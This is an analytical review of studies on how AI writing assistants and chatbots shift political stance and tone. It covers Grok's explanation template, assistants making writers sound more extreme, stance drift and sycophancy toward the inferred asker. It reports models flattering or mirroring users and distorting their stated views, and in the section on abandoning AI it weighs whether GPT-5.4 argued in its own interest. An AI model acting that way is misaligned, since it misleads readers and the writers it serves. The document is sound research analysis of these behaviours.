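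Some evidence suggests that models do edit in this way. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that models revising essays increased positive language by 37% to 54%, while human editors typically changed any category of emotion by less than 5%. But the models also increased negative language by 24% to 38%. In *CLEAR* (2025), by contrast, a Llama 3.1 model rewrote arguments and made nearly half of them clearly more negative and just over a quarter clearly more positive. Overall, it moved them towards a neutral tone.

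The tone explanation also fits poorly with the collection as a whole, where about 35% of tweets in favour of their topic are positive, compared with about 33% of tweets against it. A general push towards positive wording would not obviously help supporters on average, though it could on particular topics. Researchers could test the tone explanation with the existing data, because the tweets are labelled for both tone and side. If tone is responsible, edits should shift angry posts against feminism much more than cheerful posts against it.

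If the test succeeded, the shifts on atheism and feminism would be side effects of a preference for upbeat prose. That preference might count as a value the model holds, but it would not be a view about religion or women's rights. Tsirtsis and colleagues conclude that testing a model's directly expressed opinions is probably not enough to reveal the biases in its edits. The edits on atheism would also mislead anyone trying to predict what the model would say about it if asked.

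### Moving the bias on purpose

The researchers worried that the biases might be artefacts of their scoring method, so they tested whether changing the system prompt would shift them. They added one of six short statements to gemma-3-12b-it's system prompt, ranging from "You strongly support conservative views" to "You strongly support liberal views", and compared the results with those from the original prompt. As expected, more liberal statements made the edits more favourable to Hillary Clinton and less favourable to Donald Trump, while increasingly conservative statements weakened and then reversed the bias in favour of abortion.

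This is good evidence that the score responds to real changes in opinion, but weaker evidence that a score of zero means no change. If the classifiers treat polished AI prose as slightly more feminist than it is, the measured bias will still rise and fall with the instructions, even though the zero point is wrong. Having human readers compare the original and edited posts would be a better check on the zero point.

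One sentence of the kind a product might include reversed gemma-3-12b-it's lean on abortion. A held value persists across products by definition, so the reversal suggests that this lean is a default, which the model follows unless told otherwise. The researchers reported this check for only one of the nine models.

### Grok's explanations of abortion posts

Users of X can ask Grok, xAI's model, to explain a post they are reading. Grok adds background rather than rewriting the post, which affects how readers understand what someone else wrote. X has published the prompt template for this feature, and Tsirtsis and colleagues used it to recreate the feature outside the platform.

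They used 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts from the Twitter collection, each from a different account and still online. They inserted each post's address into the template and sent the result to a version of Grok that could search X and the web. The template asks for three short bullet points, each making one claim, so five runs per post produced 1,170 claims. OpenAI's gpt-5.4 judged whether each claim supported abortion, opposed it or was neutral.

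A true factual claim can count as taking a side here. One example in the judge's instructions, labelled as supporting abortion, is the claim that a scientific review found a fetus unlikely to feel pain until after the sixth month. If Grok's claims lean to one side, the reason may therefore be which facts it selects.

For pro-choice posts, 35% of Grok's claims supported the post's position, 10% opposed it and the rest were neutral. For pro-life posts, more than half supported the post's position and 4% opposed it. The researchers estimated two measures of bias, using a statistical model that allows for several claims coming from the same post. The support bias is the rate at which Grok supports pro-life posts minus the rate at which it supports pro-choice ones. It was 24 percentage points, with a 95% credible interval (the range that contains the true value with 95% probability, given the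 model and the data) from 9 to 38. The opposition bias, which compares how often Grok opposes each side, was 4 points in favour of the pro-life side, with an interval from 1 to 8.

Grok also supported both kinds of post more often than it opposed them, as we would expect from mirroring. The earlier method of splitting by side gives rough proportions. Adding the 24-point gap to 35% suggests that about 59% of the claims about pro-life posts were supportive. Subtracting opposing claims from supporting ones leaves 55 points towards the pro-life side for pro-life posts and 25 points towards the pro-choice side for pro-choice posts. Half the difference between 55 and 25 gives a common lean of 15 points towards the pro-life side, and half their sum gives 40 points of agreement with whichever post Grok was explaining. This agreement could arise without flattery, because someone explaining a post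 about a new abortion restriction will naturally mention facts that its author had in mind.

The common lean could also have an innocent explanation. The 39 posts on one side differ from the 39 on the other in subject and quality, and the pro-life posts might have been easier to support with background facts. To rule this out, the researchers needed to keep the posts the same and change something else.

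### Removing one guideline at a time

The template gives Grok four guidelines for a good answer. The first is to provide relevant context that is surprising, informative, educational or entertaining, and the second is to avoid stating the obvious. The third reads, "Provide truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary, but remain objective." ("Based" is internet slang for saying what one thinks without caring who disapproves.) The fourth is to include scientific studies, data or other evidence.

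Tsirtsis and colleagues ran the whole procedure four more times, leaving out a different guideline each time, an ablation like the one in the street-closure example. The first guideline made neutral claims more common, and the fourth made them less common. Only the third had a strongly one-sided effect, increasing the number of pro-life claims and reducing both pro-choice and neutral ones.

The third guideline raised the support bias by 20 points (interval 11 to 28) and the opposition bias by 5 points (interval 2 to 8). No other guideline significantly increased both. Without the third guideline, neither bias was statistically significant.

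Because the posts and the model stayed the same, differences between the two sets of posts cannot explain this effect. A constant error by gpt-5.4 cannot explain it either, since it would have affected the results both with and without the guideline. In this recreation of the feature, the guideline causes the lean, so the lean is an interface default in the sense used here.

A smaller lean could remain without the sentence. Subtracting 20 from 24 leaves about 4 points, and with only 78 posts that figure is probably very uncertain. The result also covers only one topic and one version of Grok.

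It is less certain that X's users see the same thing, because the researchers used the published template and a company can change its instructions without publishing the change. This had happened with Grok before. In July 2025, as Willison noted on his weblog, xAI blamed a run of antisemitic answers on a system prompt that included a line about not being afraid to offend "people who are politically correct". That line did not appear in the history of xAI's published prompts, which Willison attributed to a manual publishing process. The ablation shows what the published sentence does, but xAI would have to confirm that the live feature used it.

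### Why Grok read the sentence that way

Some accounts of the study are more specific than the experiment supports. The University of Oxford's *AI tools that can steer public opinion fall outside current regulation* and the researchers' own announcement, *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues, 2026), both attribute the lean to an instruction to "challenge mainstream narratives if necessary". But the ablation removed the entire sentence, including "truthful", "based" and "remain objective". The phrase about mainstream narratives could plausibly have caused the lean, and so could "based", if Grok learned the word from text in which conservatives used it often. Removing one phrase at a time would show which ones matter.

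The sentence does not mention abortion or name a political side, so something in Grok or in its search results must connect it to the pro-life position. Grok may have learned in training to treat the pro-choice view as the mainstream one, in which case challenging the mainstream would mean making pro-life claims. It may instead have learned to associate this style of instruction with conservative opinions. Or the sentence may have changed what Grok searched for, so that the pro-life lean came from the pages and posts it found.

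These explanations predict different results. On a topic where Grok treats the conservative position as mainstream, an instruction to challenge the mainstream should produce a liberal lean if Grok follows it literally, and a conservative lean if Grok treats it as a political cue. Turning off the search tools would show how much the retrieved material contributes. Giving the same template to other companies' models would show whether only Grok interprets it this way. If those models showed no lean, the cause would be the combination of X's sentence and Grok's training, and changing either could remove the lean.

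The experiment gives no evidence about anyone's intentions. Whoever wrote the sentence may have wanted to favour conservative positions, to correct what they saw as a liberal slant in the model, or just to make the explanations less dull, and the output would be the same in each case. Internal drafts or records of X's pre-launch tests could help to distinguish these motives, as could the company's decision to keep or change the sentence now that it can know the effect.

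## Three assistants that make writers sound more extreme

Tsirtsis and colleagues scored edited posts with classifiers. Röttger and colleagues instead used human readers to test whether a person who writes with an assistant comes across differently from the same person writing alone. On average, readers found writers more extreme, confident and optimistic when they used one of three leading assistants.

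### The same writers with and without help

The main study ran in June and July 2025 with 1,501 adults in the UK. Each wrote about three political propositions, drawn at random from a pool of 100 with equal numbers of left-wing and right-wing ones. For each one, they rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed at least two reasons as bullet points, and then wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. The researchers gave either the rating, the bullet points or the paragraph to Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or the version of GPT-4o then used in ChatGPT. The model wrote its own paragraph, which the writer could edit.

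Writers made changes in 23% of cases, and most of the changes were small. They preferred the AI's paragraph to their own 63% of the time. Convenience can't easily explain this, because they had already finished their own paragraph when they chose. In just over half of the cases where they chose the AI's version, they said it reflected their opinion better.

A separate group of 10,017 readers then rated the paragraphs, with about ten readers per paragraph, without knowing that an AI had written any of them. They answered 29 questions about the text and its writer, such as how clear the argument was and how much the writer probably earned. The researchers compared each writer's own version with the AI version. They left out the 16% of cases in which the writer preferred their own, since people would be unlikely to publish those AI versions.

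| Readers' impression (0–100 scale) | Average change with AI |
|---|---|
| Informative | +23.4 |
| Optimistic | +9.6 |
| Clear | +9.5 |
| Confident | +7.8 |
| Politically extreme | +4.5 |
| Friendly | +4.5 |
| Open to changing their view | −0.8 |
| Angry | −3.7 |

Readers also guessed that the AI-assisted writers were better educated and better paid. All 29 differences were statistically significant, but with nearly three million ratings even a trivial difference would be. The change in openness, for example, was less than one point.

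Readers' impressions of writers were less accurate when the writers had used AI. The researchers measured accuracy by comparing those impressions with the writers' own answers to the same questions. The result means that the assistants were not simply correcting for people's tendency to understate their views in writing. An assistant would be making that correction if, for example, someone who rated their agreement at 90 wrote a paragraph that read like a 70, and the assistant moved it to 90.

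These impressions also affected what readers did. In a follow-up experiment, 802 people decided how much of 20p to entrust to a paragraph's author and gave AI-assisted writers about 1.6p more. In another, with 7,996 people, AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers' opinions 1.4 points further on a 100-point scale. (*CLEAR* also reports that models made arguments more persuasive, even while shortening them.) Both gaps were widest for pairs of paragraphs in which the assistant had changed readers' impressions most. But the assistants changed weak writing most, so those pairs probably also contained the weakest human paragraphs, which may partly explain the AI's advantage.

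### What the model had to work from

The distortion was smaller when the model received the writer's full paragraph. Across the 20 attributes with a 0–100 scale, the average change was 10.5 points when the model had only the writer's rating and 10.2 when it had the bullet points. With the full paragraph, the average change was 6.0 points when the model was asked to "improve" it and 4.8 when asked to "rewrite" it.

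Part of the distortion therefore comes from missing information. A model that receives only the number 70 has to invent the reasons, so readers compare one person's actual reasons with invented ones. Extremity rose most with bullet points, which list a writer's reasons but don't show how strongly the writer holds the opinion. Someone with mild doubts about a policy may list three objections to it, and a model with no preference for extreme opinions could still expand them into a one-sided paragraph that makes the doubts seem like firm opposition.

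About half of the average distortion remained when the model had the whole paragraph, so missing information doesn't fully explain the distortion. The companies' system prompts probably don't either, because the researchers used the models through an API service rather than the companies' own apps. The wording of the request mattered somewhat, since "improve" and "rewrite" produced different results.

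### What a rise in extremity can reveal

Extremity here means distance from the middle of the scale, in either direction. Suppose one writer comes across at 70 on a proposition and another at 30. An assistant that exaggerates both views moves them to 75 and 25, so each becomes 5 points more extreme while their average stays at 50. An assistant that favours the proposition moves them to 75 and 35, so the first becomes 5 points more extreme and the second 5 points less. With equal numbers of writers on each side, exaggeration raises average extremity but favouritism leaves it unchanged. The average bias that Tsirtsis and colleagues estimated would reflect favouritism but not exaggeration, so their directional shifts and this polarising one could both be real.

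An assistant that mirrors its users would produce a polarising shift, but so could one that writes every argument forcefully, whoever the user is. Similarly, a barrister usually sounds surer of a case than the client does, without flattering the client.

The results give some support to a forceful house style. Writers whose own paragraphs seemed unconfident (at the 10th percentile) gained 18.3 points of confidence with AI, while those at the 90th percentile gained only 2.6. We would not expect this if the assistants amplified whatever they received. Some of the difference is a statistical artefact, because a paragraph that scored low partly by chance with its ten readers will tend to have an AI version that scores higher. But the standard deviation of the confidence ratings also fell, from 24.1 to 20.5, and chance would not explain that. Researchers could distinguish mirroring from a house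 style by telling the model that the bullet points come from somebody the user disagrees with, which should weaken mirroring but leave a house style unchanged.

Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, also found stronger opinions and friendlier language on Reddit, and attribute the stronger opinions to mirroring. They took 6.9 million posts and comments from the site's largest political forum and compared the months around ChatGPT's release in November 2022 with the same months a year earlier. After the release, liberal users' comments became more liberal and conservative users' comments more conservative, while both became less toxic. Replies that looked AI-assisted moved furthest towards the position of the post they answered. This made people more extreme when replying to allies and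 more moderate when replying to opponents.

The study's weak point is how it identified AI-assisted comments. It classed the 30% of comments that a detector rated least human as AI-assisted, whatever the real share was. The detector gave the average comment only a 28.6% probability of being human, although about three-quarters of the sample period came before ChatGPT's release. The study also measured political slant by counting phrases that Democrats or Republicans favour in Congress, so a reply that merely repeats a post's wording will seem to share its politics. The evidence for mirroring depends on the detector, though the rise in polarisation does not.

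### Agreement between developers

All three models that Röttger and colleagues tested produced a significant shift in the same direction on 18 of the 20 attributes with a 0–100 scale, and no two models ever produced significant shifts in opposite directions. The average size of the shifts was 8.8 points for Claude, 8.7 for DeepSeek and 8.6 for ChatGPT. The researchers take this as a sign that the patterns come from current AI writing assistance in general rather than from any one company's design choices.

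This is reasonable up to a point. If Claude were the only assistant that made people sound more confident, Anthropic's choices would be the most obvious cause. But the explanations for the similar edits to social media posts apply here too, including shared training text and developers training similar values into their assistants. The raters may also have had similar tastes. If they liked confident answers, they would have pushed all three models the same way.

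All of these explanations predict that a fourth model would agree too, so testing one wouldn't help us tell them apart. It would help to find or build models that differ in only one of these respects. For instance, a researcher could train the same base model twice, once with ratings from people who like confident prose and once with ratings from people who don't.

The human paragraphs could also explain part of the agreement, because paid participants wrote them for a survey. If those participants wrote with less energy than they would in a letter to a newspaper, any competent assistant would make them look more forceful.

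### Training for approval

Röttger and colleagues think the most likely cause is that developers train models to produce text that human raters favour, and that raters may favour answers that seem well informed, confident or upbeat. Their study does not test this, because they did not vary the training. The writers in the study preferred the AI paragraphs, which fits the explanation, but people might like the paragraphs just as much if the models had learned the style from newspaper columns.

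Some research on older models provides more direct evidence because it compares models with and without this kind of training, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that models with RLHF used more expressions that strengthen a claim than expressions that weaken it. Base models, and models trained only to follow instructions, used more weakening expressions.

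In the same paper, a reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03 and statements with strengtheners only 0.82. Human raters did not favour strengtheners either, but they were biased against weakeners. Approval may therefore make prose more confident by removing "perhaps" rather than by adding "definitely". Removing "perhaps" would plausibly also make an opinion seem more extreme, though the paper did not test this.

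In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024), every reward model preferred answers that came with a high confidence score, some more strongly than others. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) reports that people were less likely to find errors in assertive answers. It also reports that Llama 2, which was trained with RLHF, was more assertive than other models with answers of similar quality. The paper calls this last finding preliminary because the models' training details are not directly comparable.

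This evidence makes the approval explanation more credible, but it mostly concerns how sure a model sounds about its own answers, while Röttger and colleagues measured how sure a model makes someone else sound about politics. A model that learns to drop hedges from its own answers could easily do the same to other people's writing. Comparing one model before and after RLHF could test this.

If the approval explanation is right, the lean is a training skew from the raters. Any value the assistant holds that contributes to it would be about prose style, not politics, as with the upbeat edits to posts.

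### Making the text less extreme

Most writers did not want an assistant to make them seem more extreme. On average, they rated the acceptability of this at 35 out of 100, compared with 81 for making their writing clearer. But disclaimers about these effects did not reliably change how often another 669 writers edited or preferred the AI's paragraphs. Warnings had also failed in the experiments with planted opinions.

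Röttger and colleagues then tried to change the text itself, in a study with 769 new writers and 2,543 readers. All the models worked from bullet points, and without any intervention they made writers seem 7.4 points more extreme. One remedy was to add 113 words to the prompt, describing the problem and telling the model not to distort the writer's position. With this addition, writers seemed 6.2 points more extreme. The improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.08), though a small benefit remains possible.

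The other remedy, called reranking, was to generate ten candidate paragraphs and pick the best. The researchers used the ratings from the main study to train two reward models. One predicts the position, from 0 to 100, that readers will see in a candidate paragraph (*s*). The other uses the bullet points to predict the position that readers would see in the writer's own paragraph (*t*). The difference in extremity is then

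*d* = |*s* − 50| − |*t* − 50|

A candidate that is too extreme gets a penalty of 0.688 × *d*, and one that is too moderate gets 0.448 × |*d*|. The weights are the shares of writers in the main study who objected to each kind of distortion. Suppose readers would place the writer's own paragraph at 70 and three of the candidates at 85, 76 and 62. The candidates' penalties are 10.3, 4.1 and 3.6, so the system ranks the one at 62 first of the three, even though 76 is closer to 70.

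Reranking cut the increase in extremity from 7.4 points to 3.4, a reduction of 54.6%. It also reduced how often writers strictly preferred the AI paragraph, from 58.9% of the time to 48.8%. The assistants' boosts to perceived confidence and clarity each shrank by 27%, and their boost to perceived knowledge shrank by 17%. Attributes that readers tended to associate with extremity changed the most.

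This link suggests that the models may have no separate tendency towards extreme opinions. Readers seem to take clear, confident writing as a sign of a strong opinion, so a model that had learned only to write that way would also make people seem more extreme. But the result would look much the same if the models did have such a tendency. When two qualities tend to occur together in a set of paragraphs, picking paragraphs with less of one will usually give less of the other, regardless of why the model wrote them that way.

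The fall in preference fits the approval explanation, since writers liked the text less when it had less of the confident style that raters may have rewarded. However, the model also generated the reranked paragraphs differently, producing several candidates at a time, which may have lowered their quality. A control group that received one of the ten candidates at random would have shown how much of the fall came from the selection.

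The prompt may have failed because the model couldn't predict how strong a paragraph would seem to readers, which it must do to follow the instruction. Reranking worked, and it made that prediction using thousands of rated paragraphs. So although a held value should also survive an instruction against it, the prompt's failure may not be a sign of one.

### Essays that avoided taking sides

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Marwa Abdulhai, Isadora White and colleagues report what looks like the opposite effect. They asked 100 people in the United States to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. Of these, 45 chosen at random wrote alone, and the other 55 could use GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, however they liked. GPT-4o then classified each essay as for, against or neutral. The proportion of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among heavy users of the model than among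 people who wrote alone. This is a relative increase, so if 30% of the unaided essays had been neutral, about 51% of the heavy users' essays would have been.

The researchers randomised access to the model, but people with access chose how much to use it. Of these 55 people, 28 took less than 40% of their text from the model, and 12 refused to let it write any of their essay. Someone with no firm view about money and happiness has a reason both to write a neutral essay and to let a model write it, so heavy use and neutral essays could go together even if the model changed nobody's position. Comparing all 55 with the 45 without access would preserve the randomisation, though the light users would dilute any effect.

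Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that the model's essays fail to convey users' actual opinions. To show this, they would need to know what the heavy users thought beforehand, but the questionnaires they describe asked about AI, creativity and writing preferences.

Even if heavy use did cause the neutrality, this would not contradict the finding that assistants make writers sound more extreme. In the UK study, the model always received the writer's position in some form. In the essay study, a participant could paste in the question and ask for an essay. A model might argue strongly for any position it is given but write a balanced essay when given none. It would then make users who gave it a position seem more extreme and users who gave none seem neutral. The studies also used different models, topics and measures, so a proper comparison would give one model the same questions with and without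 the user's position.

Abdulhai and colleagues also ran an editing experiment that avoids the problem of self-selection. They had three models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, revise 86 student essays from 2021 about self-driving cars. The models moved the essays in a common direction, even when asked only to correct the grammar. The researchers say the revised essays tended to support self-driving cars, but they base this on reading examples, because their measure of meaning does not show which side a text takes.

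One student concluded that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars." When asked for a grammar edit, Anthropic's Claude Haiku removed "perhaps" and added that the country would not be ready until it could implement the cars efficiently and reap their advantages. The new sentence is more confident and more hopeful than the original, which matches what readers in the UK noticed, though it is only one example.

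Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback may be responsible, because it could reward text that most people find convincing. Both teams therefore use human approval as an explanation, one for text that takes a stronger side and the other for changes that include more neutral essays. Both could be right if raters like conviction from an assistant that knows their position and balance from one that doesn't. But because human approval could explain either result, the results give it little support until somebody measures what raters prefer in each situation.

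### From a stance to a text and back

In *Stance Drift*, Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026) chose which positions the models would argue, so their results do not depend on which users rely on AI. They gave a model a proposition and one of five stances, from "Agree strongly" to "Disagree strongly", and asked for an argument of at most 100 words. A fresh copy of the same model then classified the argument as expressing one of the five stances. They repeated this 100 times for every stance on each of 112 debate topics, with nine models.

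The results for each topic form a transition matrix, a grid with a row for each starting stance and a column for each stance the model reads back. The entry *T*ᵢⱼ is the probability that a text for stance *i* is read back as stance *j*. If every stance were preserved, the diagonal entries would all be 1 and the rest 0. The average of the diagonal is the stance preservation rate, which would be 0.2 if the model guessed at random. None of the nine models exceeded 0.7. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.593, and the table shows the percentage of its texts read back as each stance, averaged over all topics.

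| Starting stance | Same stance | Stronger, same side | Weaker, same side | Opposite side | No longer neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree strongly | 99.6 | – | 0.2 | 0.2 | – |
| Agree | 14.7 | 77.7 | – | 7.6 | – |
| Neutral | 70.3 | – | – | – | 29.7 |
| Disagree | 13.6 | 86.3 | – | 0.1 | – |
| Disagree strongly | 98.2 | – | 0.8 | 1.1 | – |

GPT-5.4 nearly always preserved strong positions and usually turned moderate ones into strong ones. This polarisation was the most common change in seven of the nine models. It resembles the increase in extremity that human readers noticed in the UK, but here the same model wrote and read the texts, so either step could have caused the change.

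To find out which, Liu and colleagues had nine people read 100 of GPT-5.4's arguments on a single proposition. Twenty argued for "Disagree". Most people labelled each of these "Disagree", while GPT-5.4 labelled them all "Disagree strongly". So GPT-5.4 exaggerated when it read the arguments, at least for this stance on this topic. It was also a less reliable reader overall, agreeing with the majority human label 47% of the time, compared with 74% for an individual person.

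Other research also suggests that models misread positions. *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) found that controlled changes in wording systematically shifted the political stance that models assigned to a text. Larger models reversed their judgement less often but moved more often to a neutral or uncertain answer. Abdulhai and colleagues used GPT-4o to identify neutral essays, so similar errors could have affected their result. The ratings from human readers are better evidence that assistants write in a more extreme way.

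### An argument for abandoning AI

The nine people read about the proposition "The use of AI should be abandoned". When GPT-5.4 had to argue for "Agree", the stance came back as "Disagree" or "Disagree strongly". Liu and colleagues treat this reversal as a failure to preserve a message and do not claim to know its cause. It looks like self-interest because the model defended AI when it should have supported abandoning it, and they do mention the science-fiction theme of AI resisting shutdown.

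The people who read the 20 arguments for "Agree" found that all of them opposed abandoning AI. One begins, "AI should not be abandoned, but its use should be approached carefully." So the reversal happened when the arguments were written. GPT-5.4 then apparently exaggerated it when reading them, because its label differed from the human one in 19 of the 20 cases. A reading mistake alone could have produced the same result. A cautious argument for abandoning AI might first admit that AI has benefits, and a model could mistake this for opposition. The researchers saw similar confusions in their data.

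A reversal in the writing could still be a mistake rather than the expression of a value. When GPT-5.4 had to argue for "Agree strongly", human readers found that it did so in all 20 texts. A preference for protecting AI would have given it more reason to reverse the position there. The model could still have a weak preference that affects its writing only when the instruction is milder.

GPT-5.4 also reversed "Agree" on other topics. Its average reversal rate over 112 propositions was 7.6%, and the one about AI can account for at most about 0.9 percentage points of that. The researchers noticed that reversals often occurred when a proposition contained a word such as "ban". GPT-5.4 may have interpreted "Agree", without "strongly", as a request for a moderate opinion. The usual moderate opinion about abandoning something is that we should regulate it instead, and this opinion appears later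 in the quoted argument.

Liu and colleagues first added instructions to check the argument against the stance, which raised the average rate of reversal for "Agree" to 19.2% with one wording and 25.2% with another. When they kept the second wording and also increased GPT-5.4's reasoning effort, the rate fell to 1.0%. We would expect this drop if the model had been misunderstanding the task, but these figures are averages over all the topics, and the result for AI might be different.

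A matched proposition on another topic would be a better test of self-interest. If GPT-5.4 also reversed "Agree" for "The use of pesticides should be abandoned", a general difficulty with proposals to abandon things would be enough to explain the result. If it did so only for AI, it would probably favour AI. This preference could still come from enthusiastic articles about AI in its training text, or from raters who liked optimistic answers about technology, rather than from self-interest.

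## Political answers that change with the person asking

Researchers often look for a model's politics by giving it a questionnaire. Answers that lean left every time could mean that the model holds left-wing opinions, or that it mirrors its users and responds to every questionnaire as if it came from the same kind of person. Similarly, when most users are on one side, a model that mirrors them seems to push them all in the same direction. Several studies have tested for mirroring by changing what the model is told about the person asking. They measure the model's answers rather than its effects on users, so they can show what a model might offer a writer but not what the writer would do with it.

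### The same questions from different people

Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave three political questionnaires to six models: GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1. They varied only the stated identity of the asker and collected 30,990 responses.

One questionnaire was the Political Compass Test, an online quiz in which people agree or disagree with 62 statements. Another was a 25-question quiz from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, which sorts people into political types. The largest had 1,540 questions from Pew's surveys. Because Pew had recorded how Democrats and Republicans answered these, the researchers could calculate whether a model's answer was closer to the Democrats' or the Republicans'.

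The study used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far, on average, one set of answers would have to move along the list of options to match another. Suppose a question has four options, from "strongly support" to "strongly oppose", and a model picks "strongly support". If 50% of Democrats picked the same option, 30% were one step away, 15% two steps and 5% three, their average distance was 0.75 steps, which is divided by the maximum of three to give 0.25. If Republicans split 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% across the same options, their distance is 0.67, so the model's answer counts as closer to the Democrats' answers.

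With no information about the asker, all six models leaned left on all three questionnaires. Their average scores on the Political Compass Test ran from −1.23 to −0.42, on a scale from −2 (left) to 2 (right). A tendency to agree with statements would not explain these scores. A model that agreed with everything would score slightly to the right, because agreeing is the right-wing response to 36 of the test's statements and the left-wing response to only 20.

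Törnberg and Schimmel then put a sentence about the asker before each question. The table shows the results for the 500 survey questions on which the two parties differed most.

| Sentence before the question | Questions on which the answer was closer to Democrats |
|---|---|
| "As a progressive Democrat, I want your view on the following question." | 85–93% |
| None | 70–77% |
| The asker is a university researcher auditing AI | Within 5 points of the figure for no sentence |
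| "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." | 14–43% |

The conservative sentence lowered the share by 28 to 62 percentage points, depending on the model. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 fell lowest, to 14–15%. On the Political Compass Test, five of the six models moved to the right of centre, while GPT-4o moved only from −1.12 to −0.50.

The progressive sentence had much less effect. Measured by distance, the average shift to the right for a conservative was 0.081 and the average shift to the left for a progressive was 0.010, a ratio of about eight to one. The exact ratio means little because the smaller number is so close to zero. A different statistical analysis of the same answers gave 13 to one, and when the researchers averaged four runs, the shift to the left disappeared. But the asymmetry itself is not in doubt, because each of the six models consistently moved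 further for the conservative than for the progressive.

### Whom the models took the asker to be

Törnberg and Schimmel think the asymmetry arises because a questionnaire with no stated asker still suggests one. To test this, they asked each model the 30 most partisan questions and had it say which answer the asker wanted to hear before giving its own. With no information about the asker, the models named the answer Democrats favour 75% of the time. This rose to 87% when the asker was the progressive and fell to 19% when it was the conservative. In a separate test, 94% of the models' descriptions of the likely asker mentioned a researcher, pollster, academic or survey analyst, and most cited the multiple-choice format as the clue.

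If the models already answer as though a left-leaning academic is asking, their answers should change little when the asker is progressive. The leftward lean that keeps appearing in questionnaire results would then come partly from the models tailoring their answers to what a left-leaning researcher would want to hear.

The 75% may instead reflect models attributing their own preferred answers to the asker, since each model gave its guess and its own answer in the same reply. On average, the models rated the unnamed asker's political views at 3.9 on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), close to the middle. It would be odd to expect a centrist to want the Democratic answer three times out of four, unless the models treat that answer as the correct or respectable one. Törnberg and Schimmel do not claim that the guesses reveal how the models produced their answers, since a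 model's account of itself can differ from what drives its output.

### The correlation between lean and accommodation

The further left a model leaned when the asker was unspecified, the further right it tended to move when the asker was conservative (a correlation of +0.80). Törnberg and Schimmel take this as a sign that the models were accommodating the asker. They argue that a model with a stable ideology should resist a conservative cue, so the most left-leaning models should have moved least.

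The correlation is weak evidence because it comes from only six models. The standard formula gives a 95% confidence interval from about −0.03 to 0.98, which includes zero.

Even a firmly established correlation could have another explanation. Suppose every model, when told that the asker is conservative, gives roughly the answers of a typical Republican. A model that starts 1.2 points left of centre and ends 0.5 points right of it moves 1.7 points, while one that starts 0.6 points left and ends in the same place moves 1.1. The more left-leaning model moves further only because it starts further from that endpoint. This would hold whether the models were pleasing the asker or treating the information as an instruction.

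The argument also assumes that a model with a stronger lean changes its answers less under pressure. But one model could give very left-wing answers by default and abandon them at the slightest prompting, while another gave mildly left-wing answers to everyone. The correlation is evidence against a fixed ideology that resists pressure, but not against a default lean that changes easily.

Much of the asymmetry probably arises because the models had limited room to move left. Judging by the midpoints of the ranges in the table, the models started at about 74%. The progressive sentence raised this to 89%, which is 58% of the way to the maximum, and the conservative sentence lowered it to about 29%, which is 61% of the way to zero. By this rough measure, the two sentences had similarly strong effects. Törnberg and Schimmel acknowledge that a ceiling is one natural explanation and that it also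 predicts the +0.80 correlation. A ceiling does not explain why the models started so close to it, which is the point in dispute.

### A cue that could be an instruction

"As a conservative Republican, I want your view" identifies the person asking, but a model might also read it as a request for the view a conservative Republican would give. If so, the experiment partly measured how well the models follow instructions. In *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models* (2025), a short review of how researchers measure sycophancy, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues similarly warn that prompts describing a person may confuse sycophancy with ordinary personalisation. They recommend neutral terms such as "response alignment" unless a study measures how people perceive the behaviour.

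Törnberg and Schimmel reply that the models expected a Democratic answer even when the prompt had no instruction. This shows that the models had some expectation about the asker, but it doesn't show how they interpreted the conservative sentence. The researchers also cite the correlation, but instruction-following could produce that too, as the example above shows.

Two further versions of the prompt give better evidence. In one, the asker was a researcher at the conservative Heritage Foundation, and in the other, a researcher at the progressive Center for American Progress. Both said only that they were studying policy attitudes. Neither version contained wording that could be read as a request to adopt someone's view, yet the answers showed the same asymmetric pattern, with smaller shifts, so information about the asker seems to matter by itself. The shifts may have been smaller because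 an employer is a weaker clue to someone's politics, or because part of the original effect came from the ambiguous wording. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that instruction-following almost certainly contributes.

In a cleaner test, the conservative asker would say that she knows her own opinion and wants the model's. The model should then return to its usual answers if it had only misread the request, but it would still have a reason to agree with her if it was trying to please her.

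### A default lean as well as accommodation

Two main explanations fit the data. The models may have no political lean of their own and give each person the answers that person seems likely to want. Or they may lean left by default and also adjust their answers to suit the asker. Both explanations predict left-leaning answers to an ordinary questionnaire, more conservative answers for a conservative, and little change for a progressive. They are more likely to predict different answers for people who are neither academics nor openly partisan.

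Törnberg and Schimmel tried three such people on the 30 most partisan questions. Averaging their figures for the six models gives these distances from the Democrats' answers, where a lower number means closer:

| Asker | Average distance from Democrats |
|---|---|
| Progressive Democrat | 0.19 |
| Student doing civics homework | 0.25 |
| No information | 0.26 |
| Retiree with a survey from the mail | 0.29 |
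| "Ordinary American" answering a survey | 0.29 |
| Conservative Republican | 0.72 |

The lean hardly changed for the retiree or the ordinary American. If the models leaned left only to please academics, the lean should have shrunk much more. Accommodation alone could still explain the result if the models expect retirees and ordinary Americans to want Democratic answers too, but the researchers did not ask about this for those three people. In any case, a model that gave left-leaning answers to everyone except self-declared conservatives would behave just like a model with a left-leaning default.

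A default lean plus accommodation therefore fits these results at least as well as accommodation alone, and it requires fewer guesses about what kind of user the models infer. Törnberg and Schimmel's conclusion is compatible with this explanation. They call the baseline lean real, doubt that anyone can write a neutral prompt, and do not claim that the lean would disappear under one.

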